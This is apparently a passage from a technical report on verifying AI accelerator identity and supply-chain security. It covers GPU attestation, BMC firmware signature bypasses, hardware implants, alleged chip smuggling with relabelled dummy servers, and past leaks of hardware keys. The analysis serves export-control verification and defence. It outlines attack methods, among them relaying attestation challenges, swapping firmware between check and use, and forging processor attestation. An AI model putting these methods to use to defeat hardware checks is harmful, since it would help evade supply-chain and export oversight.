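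More seriously, Tashdid and colleagues only simulated the PUF, on five virtual chips, and it needs an interposer with switchable routes, which commercial packages rarely have. Enrollment also runs on a tester at the test house. The threat model assumes a trusted environment for this step, which a signed test program and an HSM are meant to provide. If the packager has already mounted the wrong die, enrollment will bind that die to the package unless the vendor separately checks that the die's signature is genuine.

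### Inspecting a finished package

X-rays pass easily through silicon and show metal well. An inspector can use them to count the dies, compare their outlines and solder contacts with the design, and look for extra components. X-rays don't show what a die's transistors do, so two dies of the same design look alike. The finest wires in a silicon interposer are less than a micrometre wide, and a three-dimensional scan fine enough to show them covers only a small area. If each scan covers a square 2 millimetres across and takes an hour, scanning an interposer 50 millimetres square takes 625 scans, or 26 days.

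Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound into the package and record the echoes. Air gaps reflect ultrasound strongly, so the method is good at finding cracks and badly filled epoxy, which a die recovered from another package might well have. The method can't distinguish a carefully mounted substitute from a genuine die. Tall memory stacks are also hard to inspect, because they return so many overlapping echoes that the lower layers are hard to see.

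Electrical tests can compare a package's speed, power use and leakage with those of known good units. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses one die to check its surroundings through the power wiring that all the dies share. This die draws current at a range of frequencies and measures the resulting small voltage changes, whose pattern depends on the circuits connected to the wiring, even inactive ones.

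Researchers ran tests on an AMD FPGA, a chip with three dies mounted on an interposer, whose logic users can reconfigure. From one die, they could distinguish an encryption circuit on the neighbouring die from a version with a malicious addition. They could also tell whether a design used 129 or 133 of the interposer's connections.

But they made all these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, and never physically swapped a die or altered an interposer. Real packages of the same model also differ slightly, and a check would have to distinguish those differences from tampering. The method needs reference measurements of a good package. As with *InterPUF*, if these were taken after a swap, they would record the swapped die as normal.

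### Remarked and recycled chips

*AuthenTree*, *InterPUF* and *ChipletQuake* all treat die substitution or tampering as a possible threat, but none starts from a documented case in an AI accelerator. The lack of a documented case in these papers is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because buyers rarely open a working $30,000 package to inspect the dies.

Ordinary counterfeiting is much simpler. A remarker replaces the label on a cheap chip with that of a better one, and a recycler sells used chips as new. Harrison recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's article that some 15 years ago manufacturers marked the die or package, and anyone could copy the mark and produce 100 replicas. Device keys are a good defence against false labels, because a remarked H100 still presents its own certificate, which a buyer can compare with the label. They don't expose a recycled chip, because its identity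 is still valid. The vendor could help by telling buyers when a chip first contacted its attestation service.

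## What can board and server makers change?

Board and server makers can't copy or change a finished GPU's device key if the vendor has closed the test ports, because the key is on the die. But they control almost everything around the GPU. They load firmware into the board's flash memory, add the small computer that manages the server, and attach the serial numbers and labels that inspectors read. This lets them fake a lot about a machine without faking the chip's identity.

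### What the GPU checks at startup

A GPU loads some of its firmware from a flash memory chip on its board and some from the driver on the server. Some Nvidia boards also have an external root of trust (eRoT), a separate security chip that controls the flash memory. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. Their paper and an Nvidia engineer's answers on the NVIDIA Developer Forums describe how an H100 on such a board starts up:

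1. The eRoT starts first and authenticates the firmware in the flash memory.
2. A security processor on the GPU die authenticates the same firmware again, using code in its own ROM.
3. The driver supplies firmware for another processor, which manages the GPU. The security processor copies the first part of this firmware and checks Nvidia's signature. That part then copies the rest into the GPU's memory and checks it too.
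4. The GPU starts a third processor, which is the only one with access to the device key, according to Nvidia's patents.

If a board maker puts its own code in the flash memory, the GPU should refuse to run it. Replacing the eRoT with a chip that approves everything wouldn't help, because the GPU also checks the code itself. Boards without an eRoT rely on the GPU's check alone. The eRoT also controls updates to the flash memory, and it can attest to itself and the flash contents without involving the GPU.

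Signatures don't stop a board maker from loading an old version of Nvidia's firmware with a known flaw, because the signature on that version stays valid. The GPU could block old versions, or a verifier could reject them using the attestation report, which identifies the firmware.

A board maker or server owner can also change settings. The H100 can store its mode setting, confidential or ordinary, in a small memory chip outside the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. In ordinary mode, whoever administers the server can freely read and alter the GPU's memory and control registers.

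Even confidential mode leaves some gaps for someone who controls the server. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. About 333,000 returned non-zero values in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. No public document explains what those 1,042 do. The researchers also found that the GPU and the driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the accompanying metadata readable. An attacker could change that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. None of the findings, which the researchers reported to Nvidia, exposes the device key.

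### The management controller

Servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that runs whenever the machine has power. Administrators use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system over a network, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* explains. According to Hudson's 2018 conference talk *Modchips of the State*, many BMCs can also imitate a USB drive, read the server's main memory, and modify the main processor's firmware. On some systems, they are also connected to the TPM.

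The server maker usually signs the BMC's firmware itself. The signature is meant to stop anyone else from altering the firmware, but it doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest server maker. The board maker can't sign GPU firmware, because it doesn't have Nvidia's signing key.

Nvidia designed the H100's confidential mode to withstand a hostile BMC. The eRoT is more exposed to one, because verifiers get its certificates through interfaces such as Redfish, a server management standard usually implemented on the BMC. Nvidia certifies every eRoT under its own root, so a hostile BMC can't forge a valid certificate. But it could forward a verifier's challenge to a genuine eRoT in another server and return the answer.

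Outsiders have also found ways past the signature checks on BMC firmware. In January 2025, the US server maker Supermicro issued a fix for a flaw that Nvidia's security researchers had found in how its BMCs check new firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), written for the security company Binarly, explains the flaw. The BMC read a table in the new firmware image to find the signed parts, hashed those parts, and checked the signature on the hash. An attacker could move the genuine parts to unused space, point the table at them, and put other code in their original place, and the hash would still match.

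Ivanov got around the fix and found a similar flaw in another Supermicro board. That board's root of trust checked only the first stage of the BMC's startup, so the BMC ran an altered operating system. The Hacker News (2025) gives the two new flaws severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10. The scores are probably medium because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC. A distributor or previous owner might have had that access, and the altered firmware would remain after the server's operating system was reinstalled.

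The next fixes failed too. Supermicro released another set in January 2026, and Ivanov (2026) concluded in *Have you patched?* that these worked, more than a year and three rounds of patches after the first disclosure. But Supermicro was still signing with the same keys, and on one board the new checks ran in a part of the BMC that an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass.

### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

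Bloomberg Businessweek had already made a more dramatic allegation about Supermicro in October 2018. It reported that Chinese agents had hidden a chip the size of a grain of rice on the company's server boards during manufacturing, which supposedly gave them access through the BMC. The boards had allegedly reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. By Hudson's count, Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six national security officials and three senior people at Apple.

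The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, by Amazon's chief information security officer, denied that Amazon had ever found modified hardware in its own Supermicro boards or those of Elemental, a company it acquired in 2015.

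The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* notes that the British statement didn't completely rule out spy chips on Supermicro boards. The US director of national intelligence went a little further and said officials had seen no evidence of tampering.

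Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine its boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, named the firm as Nardello & Co, citing a person familiar with the work. The firm tested what Supermicro (2018) called a representative sample, including the model in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by the companies the article named, and found nothing malicious. Fleishman (2018), in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*, notes that Supermicro didn't publish the report. A sample could also miss an implant meant for a few customers. Hudson also describes an independent group that took Supermicro boards apart and X-rayed them. The group found some unexpected parts, but they turned out to be harmless.

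In February 2021, Bloomberg reported in a second investigation that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010. Bloomberg blamed tampering with Supermicro's boards. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg also described an incident at Intel in 2014 and an FBI investigation that began in 2012. Supermicro (2021) replied that the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation, but acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question the company couldn't verify. The National Security Agency said it couldn't confirm that the incident Bloomberg asked about had happened.

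In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who objected that such a large story relied on third- and fourth-hand sources. Hackett conceded that some kind of espionage may have taken place, but asked why no spy chip had turned up in public. Bloomberg hadn't retracted either story.

The best reason to doubt Bloomberg's 2018 report of chips implanted on Supermicro boards is that nobody seems to have published a photograph of one. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered the attack plausible but argued that somebody would have produced a photograph if the chips had been on boards in large numbers. If 30 companies had been affected, many engineers would have had access to one of the chips. The public evidence therefore doesn't support Bloomberg's account, but it can't show whether US agencies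 secretly investigated Supermicro, because outsiders can't see their files.

### Implants that researchers have built

Technical experts who rejected the details of Bloomberg's story mostly agreed that hardware implants are feasible, according to a review by DSHR's Blog (2018). Hudson built one that replaced a tiny resistor on the wire carrying data from the BMC's flash memory to the BMC. It had only two connections, so it drew its power from the data signal and could turn a 1 into a 0 but not the reverse. This was enough because the empty space in the BMC's file storage is all ones. As the data passed by, the implant wrote a short script into that space, and the BMC ran it.

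On real hardware, Hudson's implant worked about one time in eight. Failures didn't usually crash the machine, which would make the implant harder to notice. The implant is outside the flash chip, so inspecting the chip's contents or replacing the chip wouldn't reveal it.

*Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the security researcher Monta Elkins altered a Cisco firewall in 2019 with a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and chips that cost about $2. Elkins took the implanted chip from a hobbyist circuit board, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*.

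Adding such an implant at a factory that makes bare circuit boards isn't easy. Hudson notes that optical and electrical tests would catch altered wiring, and that the factory doesn't know which customer will get which board. He thinks intercepting a finished server during shipping, as the NSA is known to have done, is more practical because it limits the implant to one target. A server maker would have the same advantage if it assembled machines for a known customer.

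None of these implants would forge a chip identity. The GPU's device key doesn't travel between the BMC and its flash memory, so an implant there can't copy it. The implant also can't sign a device certificate. It could spy on the server or help with the kind of forwarding a compromised BMC can do.

An implant on the GPU's own flash memory would have to get past the signature checks. It could do this if the chip reads the firmware once to check it and again to run it, by supplying genuine firmware the first time and altered code the second. NCC Group, a security company, says it has built tools for an attack through a BMC's flash connection that works even with secure boot. The H100 prevents this swap for firmware that comes from the driver by copying each part before checking it, but it is unclear whether the chip does the same for firmware in the board's flash memory.

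### GPUs on new boards

Chinese factories already move GPUs from their original boards to new ones. TechRadar describes a video of one factory removing the GPUs and memory chips from Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards and mounting them on custom server boards. Robotic arms extract the parts, and automated equipment solders them to the new boards.

Fraudsters may sell the stripped boards as complete graphics cards. One buyer opened an RTX 5090 bought through Amazon and found the GPU and memory missing. Wccftech's *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM Chips Torn Off PCB* speculates that the board came from one of these conversion factories.

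Businesses in China also repair data-centre GPUs that the US bars from export there, including the H100. Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* mentions a company that says it repairs up to 200 AI chips a month and charges about 10 per cent of a chip's original price. The repairs described include replacing fans and memory chips, which isn't direct evidence that anyone is remounting H100s. But remounting takes similar skills, and a buyer willing to pay smugglers' prices could probably find someone to do it.

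An H100 moved to a new board would keep its device key and certificate. It should still pass attestation if the new board supplied power, a connection to the server, and a copy of the Nvidia-signed firmware from the old board. Attestation by the GPU therefore doesn't prove that it is on its original board. This helps a regulator track chips, because a smuggler can't remove a GPU's identity by changing its board. A regulator with the serial number on file could recognise the GPU whenever it responded to a request, although the smuggler could prevent it from responding.

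If the original board had an eRoT, the vendor could detect the move by recording which GPU and eRoT left the factory together. A new combination would also appear after an honest repair, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud.

### Dummy servers with real labels

US prosecutors have described a cheaper way to hide smuggled chips. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder whose indictment helped advance the Chip Security Act, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

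The server maker's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. The indictment alleges that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, because the real ones were already gone. Some of the dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded the two of them.

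These are allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and another defendant was a fugitive when the department announced the charges.

If the allegations are true, the group didn't need to tamper with any chip's identity, because it expected the inspectors to rely on what they could see. A dummy server can't sign a random number with a GPU's device key. If a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000, then $510 million buys 1,700 servers, and a smuggler would need 13,600 cloned keys, instead of stickers, to produce a signature for every missing GPU. The inspector would still have to make sure that the signatures came from the machines in the warehouse, and not over a network from the real GPUs in China.

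Liaw was also a board member and senior vice president of the server maker. A regulator who checks serial numbers against a server maker's records relies on that company's staff, and prosecutors say these defendants helped falsify records to get sales approved.

### Identities a board maker can create

A board maker can create any identity that depends only on its own statements or signature. For identities under Nvidia's root, it can usually only move the chip that holds the key.

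| Identity | What supports it | Can the board maker create a false one? | Can it move a real one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a board, server or box | Nothing but the sticker | Yes | Yes, with a hair dryer |
| Serial number in the board's ordinary memory | The board maker's records | Yes | Yes, by copying the number |
| Certificate under the server maker's root | The server maker's signing key | Yes, if it is the server maker | Yes, with the chip that holds the key |
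| eRoT certificate | Nvidia's signing keys | Not without access to Nvidia's signing process | Yes, by moving the eRoT |
| GPU device certificate | Nvidia's signing keys | Not without access to Nvidia's signing process | Yes, by moving the GPU |

The eRoT, a Microchip part with an Nvidia certificate, is the least certain entry. Nvidia's public guidance doesn't establish whether it gets its key at Microchip, at an Nvidia site or on the board maker's production line. If it gets the key on the production line, the board maker has much the same opportunities to copy keys or submit false certificate requests as a test house has with a GPU. The facility keys for Nvidia's switch trays show that Nvidia ties some signing to the factories that assemble its products.

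A false eRoT identity wouldn't be enough to fake an H100 if the verifier also asked the GPU for a report. A regulator who counted accelerators by their eRoTs would be easier to fool. If someone removed the GPU from a board, the eRoT might still work and could sign an accurate report about the flash memory beside it.

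## What do past leaks of hardware keys show?

None of the best-known leaks of hardware keys is known to have begun at a foundry or chip test house. Most of the keys came from vendors' networks, computer makers' files or messages between companies. This is only mildly reassuring, because these are just the leaks that were discovered, and a careful thief in a factory would try to hide the theft.

The table lists nine cases since 2010. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), a review for the security company Binarly, describes the last five. The table leaves out keys that a faulty generator made guessable, as in Taiwan's smart cards.

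| Case | Keys | Where they got out | Scale | How the leak came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP, 2010 | Master key for video copy protection | Unknown | Every device using version 1 | Somebody posted the key online | Later versions use a different system |
| SIM cards, 2010–11 | Secrets shared by SIM cards and phone networks | Mainly in transit between companies | At least 85,000 cards, perhaps millions | Leaked documents, in 2015 | Advice to encrypt key files and use newer cards |
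| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Seeds of login tokens | RSA's network | Up to 40 million tokens | RSA's staff saw data leaving | New tokens for some customers |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Two keys for signing Windows software | Nvidia's network | Windows PCs in general | The thieves published them | Rules that block the certificates |
| LCFC, 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one other firmware key | A GitHub page linked to this laptop maker | 47 products | The page was public | No easy fix for machines already sold |
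| MSI, 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys and 28 others | MSI's network | 116 devices for the Boot Guard keys alone | The thieves published them | No easy fix for machines already sold |
| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys for Secure Boot | Files from a computer maker | About 10 per cent of firmware examined | Binarly noticed a warning in the key's name | Firmware updates and a tool to replace the key |
| Clevo, 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | A firmware update anyone could download | At least 15 firmware images | A tip to Binarly | No easy fix for machines already sold |
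| AMD, 2025 | Key used in checking processor updates | Never secret: an example from a NIST publication | EPYC and Ryzen processors | Google's researchers found it | Processor updates |

The stolen Nvidia keys had nothing to do with GPU identities. Nvidia had used them to sign drivers and other programs for Windows.

### The SecurID seeds

A SecurID token is a key fob that shows a new six-digit number about once a minute. To log in, its owner types that number along with a password. The token calculates the number from the time and a secret seed, and a server with the same seed checks it. RSA's "token records" contained these seeds, which made them the most dangerous kind of enrollment record. But Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* points out that a thief would still have to find out which of about 40 million tokens a particular victim carried.

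In March 2011, an employee noticed unusual data leaving RSA's network and shut down production. Two former executives told the podcast Malicious Life that the company took nearly three days to work out that the thieves had stolen an encrypted file of SecurID secrets. Nobody knew whether the thieves also had the key to the file. At a meeting of senior managers, one person said that RSA didn't have to tell anyone because no law or contract required it. Art Coviello, who ran the company, overruled this, and RSA announced the theft 21 hours after confirming it.

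In June, RSA confirmed that somebody had used the stolen data in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). This suggests the thieves could read the file. RSA then offered new tokens to some customers. Its parent company, EMC, spent $66 million replacing tokens and monitoring transactions, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

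Accounts of the damage conflict. Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*, told a House committee in October that RSA knew of only one attack involving the stolen data, and that it had failed. Alexander (2012), in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, told the Senate five months later that intruders had breached the systems of "some non-DoD users". As head of US Cyber Command, Alexander may have known of cases that RSA didn't. But he doesn't name the victims, and he calls the stolen data "certificates", which SecurID seeds are not. Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced.

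### SIM keys stolen in transit

Each SIM card holds a secret number that the phone network also has. The card and the network use it to authenticate the phone and encrypt its calls. Phone companies usually pay a supplier to write this number onto the card at a "personalisation centre", which does much the same job as a test house that injects device keys. The supplier then sends the phone company a file with the numbers for the whole batch of cards.

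Citing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, The Intercept (2015) reported that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the American NSA had stolen such keys in bulk. The main target was Gemalto, the largest supplier, which made about 2 billion SIM cards a year. According to GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), companies often emailed key files with weak encryption or none at all, and GCHQ searched intercepted messages for them. A trial of automated searching found 7,802 keys in one fortnight. The Intercept reported that in another fortnight, messages associated with six email addresses yielded 85,000. It puts the total for that quarter in the millions, far more than the automated trial found, although analysts also collected keys by hand.

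GCHQ also tried to infiltrate Gemalto. A slide reads "believe we have their entire network", and a later operation targeted staff in Poland to gain access to personalisation centres.

Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the report. It accepted that an operation had probably taken place and linked this to two intrusions it had detected in 2010, but said the spies had reached only its office networks, where it kept no SIM keys. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali phone company that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys, and argued that stolen keys exposed only calls on old 2G networks. But the cryptographer Matthew Green had told The Intercept that spies needed the keys most for newer networks, whose encryption is harder to break.

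Six days isn't long to investigate events nearly five years old, and Gemalto's security team had at first found no trace of them. Still, GCHQ's own figures give Gemalto some support. Of the 1,719 associations GCHQ counted between email addresses and key traffic, only 38 involved SIM suppliers, compared with 743 for makers of network equipment and 603 for phone companies. GCHQ suggested that SIM suppliers might have started using strong encryption. But the count includes only messages that GCHQ could intercept and read, so it doesn't rule out thefts inside a personalisation centre. The evidence best supports the view that GCHQ stole many keys in transit and wanted to steal more at the source, but it's unknown whether it succeeded there.

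If accelerators generate their own keys, a thief who intercepts the factory's files gets only public keys.

### MSI's Boot Guard keys

Intel's Boot Guard is meant to stop a PC from running altered firmware. During manufacture, the PC maker stores a hash of its public key in the machine's fuses. At each start, the machine checks that the public key supplied with the firmware matches this hash and that the key verifies the firmware's signature. Anyone with the matching private key can therefore sign firmware that every machine with that hash will accept.

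In April 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. Matrosov and Pagani found four Boot Guard private keys in the archive and matched them to 116 MSI devices. Another 27 keys could sign firmware images for 57 MSI products. An Intel key for computer makers, also in the archive, affected 14 devices from several manufacturers, so MSI's poor security weakened other companies' products too.

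MSI could use new keys in future models, but it had no easy way to change the fused hash in machines it had already sold. Those machines accept only firmware signed with the leaked keys, so MSI would presumably have to keep using those keys to sign their updates.

A vendor can limit such damage by using more keys. Secure Boot checks a PC's operating system before it starts. In the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani scanned, Acer had only six different keys at the top of this system, while Lenovo had 154. Fewer keys are easier to protect, but each leak affects more machines. A chip vendor faces the same choice when deciding whether to give each factory its own signing key.

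### One device key or the master key

The HDCP leak shows most clearly why a vendor's own key is more useful to a thief than a device's key. HDCP encrypts video sent between devices, such as from a disc player to a television. In version 1, each device has a public list v of 40 bits and a secret list of 40 numbers. The secret list equals Mv, where M is a 40-by-40 table of secret numbers that only the licensing company should have.

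If a thief copies the secret list from one television, the licensing company can blacklist that television's v. But a thief who has M can choose a new v and calculate Mv as often as they like, so blacklisting these invented devices is futile. The same is true of revoking one forged GPU certificate while the forger still has the provisioner's key.

The thief may have calculated M without breaking into the licensing company. Multiplying by M is linear, so anyone who extracts the secrets of 40 suitable devices can solve for M. Cryptographers had warned of this in 2001. Nvidia's certificates don't have this weakness, because even a thousand stolen device keys wouldn't help a thief calculate the key that certified them.

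### Keys extracted from finished chips

The owner of a chip may be able to extract a key even if every factory was honest. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted one from an Intel server processor by monitoring its connection to memory with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. To sign a report, Intel's software picks a random number k and computes kG a few bits of k at a time, looking up precomputed multiples of G in a memory table. The researchers learned to recognise the encrypted table entries, so they could see which ones the software used and work out k. With k and one signature, they could calculate the secret key.

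The processor was fully up to date, and Intel's attestation system trusted it. The researchers could use the processor's key to sign false reports on any computer.

This also undermined Nvidia's attestation, even though no GPU key was stolen. An H100 in confidential mode has to work with a processor that supports confidential computing. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs on groups of servers, calls this processor the "attestation trust anchor". The verifier relies on it to show that the software requesting the GPU's report is genuine and protected. Chuang and colleagues faked the processor's report and combined it with a real Nvidia report from a different computer. They then ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without any protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

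The GPU's signature was valid, but the verifier wrongly assumed that the GPU was in the machine it was communicating with. Extracting the GPU's own key this way would be much harder because the H100's memory is inside the package, where nobody can simply plug in a probe.

The attack extracts one processor's key at a time, so it would be more useful to a cloud company that wants to read its customers' data than to a smuggler who has to account for thousands of GPUs. A cloned identity would not by itself prove that someone copied the key at the factory, because a key extracted from the finished chip produces identical signatures.

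Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a protected program on an AMD processor, and they report that Intel says it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD offers no fix either, because it doesn't promise protection against physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Flashbots note that an attestation from a large data centre looks the same as one from a garage. Several cryptocurrency projects have therefore begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats such evidence of custody as separate from a report about software, and that distinction applies equally to GPUs.

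### Where the leaks began

RSA, Nvidia and MSI lost keys from their own networks. The laptop makers LCFC and Clevo apparently exposed keys in files that anyone could download, and the PKfail key came from a leak at the industrial computer maker AAEON. The SIM keys leaked mainly while companies were sending them to each other. AMD's key was public from the start, and nobody has established how the HDCP master key leaked. So none of the nine cases points to a foundry or a chip test house, although LCFC and Clevo do work similar to that of AI server builders.

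Nine cases are too few to show that factory leaks are rare. If 28 per cent of all leaks began at foundries and test houses, a random sample of nine would still include no such leaks about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The sample is also far from random. Binarly can look for leaked firmware keys because manufacturers put their firmware online, but no outsider can search a test house's logs. Extortionists publish stolen files to punish a victim who won't pay, but somebody who wants to clone accelerators would keep the theft secret, because the vendor would revoke the identities if it found out. In a 2011 Verizon study that Coviello cites, victims learned of 86 per cent of the breaches from an outside party. A test house that discovered a theft might also say nothing, for fear of losing customers.

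The known cases are therefore weak evidence that factories are safe. They are much better evidence that keys are at risk when they are kept on vendors' office networks or with business partners. A buyer who asks only about factory security would miss those risks.

### How long leaked keys stayed trusted

The PKfail keys came from AMI, which supplies firmware to computer makers. AMI had put "DO NOT TRUST" in the name of its test keys, but manufacturers shipped products with them anyway. The private half of one key leaked in 2023. The share of affected devices kept rising until Binarly announced the problem in July 2024, then fell sharply. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025. Owners of older devices need to install a firmware update or use a replacement tool from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws. Fixing these devices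 may take a while, because the test keys also turned up in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines, according to TechSpot.

Boot Guard keys last longer because their hashes are in fuses. Some firmware released in 2025 still relied on keys that leaked in 2022 or 2023. An expiry date doesn't always stop a stolen key from being used. Nvidia's two stolen certificates expired in 2014 and 2018, but in 2022 Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, under an exception for old certificates.

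Revocation lists can also be incomplete. Microsoft and the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind Secure Boot, each publish a list of programs that PCs should refuse to start. Matrosov and Pagani found that the Forum's list lacked some entries, which left manufacturers who used it open to a publicly known attack for more than six months. A regulator and a cloud company that kept separate lists of revoked GPUs could have the same problem.

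### From tokens and PCs to accelerators

Nvidia could withdraw trust from a stolen provisioner key much faster than MSI could replace its fused keys, because verifiers can check every certificate with Nvidia's status server. But Nvidia might keep trusting the key while it looked for another solution, because revoking it would also make verifiers reject genuine chips. In the earlier example, revoking a factory key affected 400,000 genuine accelerators worth $12 billion, about 180 times the $66 million that RSA's parent spent after the SecurID theft.

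SecurID tokens and SIM cards share their secrets with a server, which has to keep copies for as long as the tokens and cards are in use. Nertney says that Nvidia destroys any copies of an H100's private key during manufacturing, so they should exist only briefly, but a thief could take them before then.

PC firmware keys also pass among chip makers, firmware suppliers and dozens of brands. A vendor that signs for a few accelerator models can keep its keys in far fewer places, which should make accidental leaks less common. Deliberate theft may be more of a concern, since governments care about where AI chips are and what they compute. The SIM case shows that intelligence agencies will hack a supplier to get its customers' keys.

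No theft of GPU device keys has become public, but there has been little time for one to emerge. GCHQ's 2010 key collection stayed secret until 2015. Nvidia has run its status service for H100 certificates since July 2023, so a theft that year would become public in 2028 if it stayed secret as long.

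## Where are these steps done, and what does concentration change?

Most leading AI accelerators pass through Taiwan during manufacturing, and a handful of companies do much of the work. This concentration makes the factories easier to watch, but one breach could affect a large share of the world's supply. The new plants in the US change this less than one might expect, because most of them belong to the same companies.

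### The sites in 2026

Nvidia relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing and wrote in its February 2026 annual report that its supply chain is "mainly concentrated in Asia". The table draws on that report, Nvidia's June account of its Taiwanese partners, TVBS's *AI Chip Testing Demand Transforms KYEC* (2026), and an Nvidia press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*.

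| Step | Companies | Known sites |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC, the world's largest foundry; Samsung for some Nvidia chips | Mostly Taiwan; some in Arizona |
| Wafer sort | KYEC, a test house; others unknown | Miaoli County, Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor | Mostly Taiwan; Amkor's sites for this work unclear |
| Final test | KYEC, SPIL, Amkor | Mostly Taiwan |
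| Boards and servers | Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Pegatron, Inventec | Taiwan, Texas |
| Writing the device key | Unknown | Unknown |

Rival vendors share these factories. Nvidia reportedly takes more than half of TSMC's 2026 output of CoWoS, which mounts dies and memory on an interposer (Brown, 2026, *Taiwan Packaging and Test Takes Center Stage in Q2 2026*). The broker KGI (2026) names Broadcom and MediaTek among TSMC's other major CoWoS customers for 2027, and links CoWoS growth to demand for both GPUs and Google's TPUs. TSMC does some of this packaging in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, where it runs two plants and will add three more (The Next Web, *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*).

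KYEC tests Nvidia's accelerators, and TVBS expects it to get more business from chips designed by AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the first quarter of 2026, KYEC earned 32.1 per cent of its revenue from wafer sort and 58.9 per cent from final test, according to Quartr's *King Yuan Electronics Company (2449) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. KYEC therefore does both tests, though these figures don't show whether it does both on the same chips. SPIL belongs to ASE, the largest packaging and test group. Amkor "already packages and tests" chips across Nvidia's range of AI accelerators, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Commits $1.5B to Expand Amkor’s U.S. Advanced Packaging*.

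There is less evidence that these steps are done in Southeast Asia. ASE has a plant in Malaysia and Amkor has one in Vietnam, but Nvidia doesn't mention any accelerator work in either country when it describes its manufacturing. Singapore is a more likely location, because KYEC (2026) opened a plant there on 22 May that can do wafer sort, burn-in and final test. KYEC lists high-performance AI products among the plant's main markets.

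Server assembly is also centred on Taiwan, where parts from 25 factory sites come together in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. Many of the finished machines leave the island. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the US and Europe. Nvidia says it is expanding into Latin America. Mexico is the most likely location because Foxconn already builds servers there.

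### Where does the key go in?

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya argues that every AI chip gets a unique number in its fuses during wafer sort, while it is still at the foundry. nacicankaya infers this from an industry standard for chip serial numbers, not from anything TSMC or Nvidia has published about a particular GPU. The step may also happen outside the foundry, because KYEC does wafer sort too. A serial number also isn't a device key, and a factory could write the serial number at wafer sort and the key at final test, as OpenTitan does.

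If an Nvidia GPU gets its key at wafer sort, TSMC or KYEC probably runs the machine that writes the key or makes the chip generate it. If the GPU gets its key at final test, KYEC, SPIL or Amkor probably does this. Most of the plausible sites are in Taiwan, but a regulator would have to ask Nvidia which one to inspect.

### How far the new plants have moved each step

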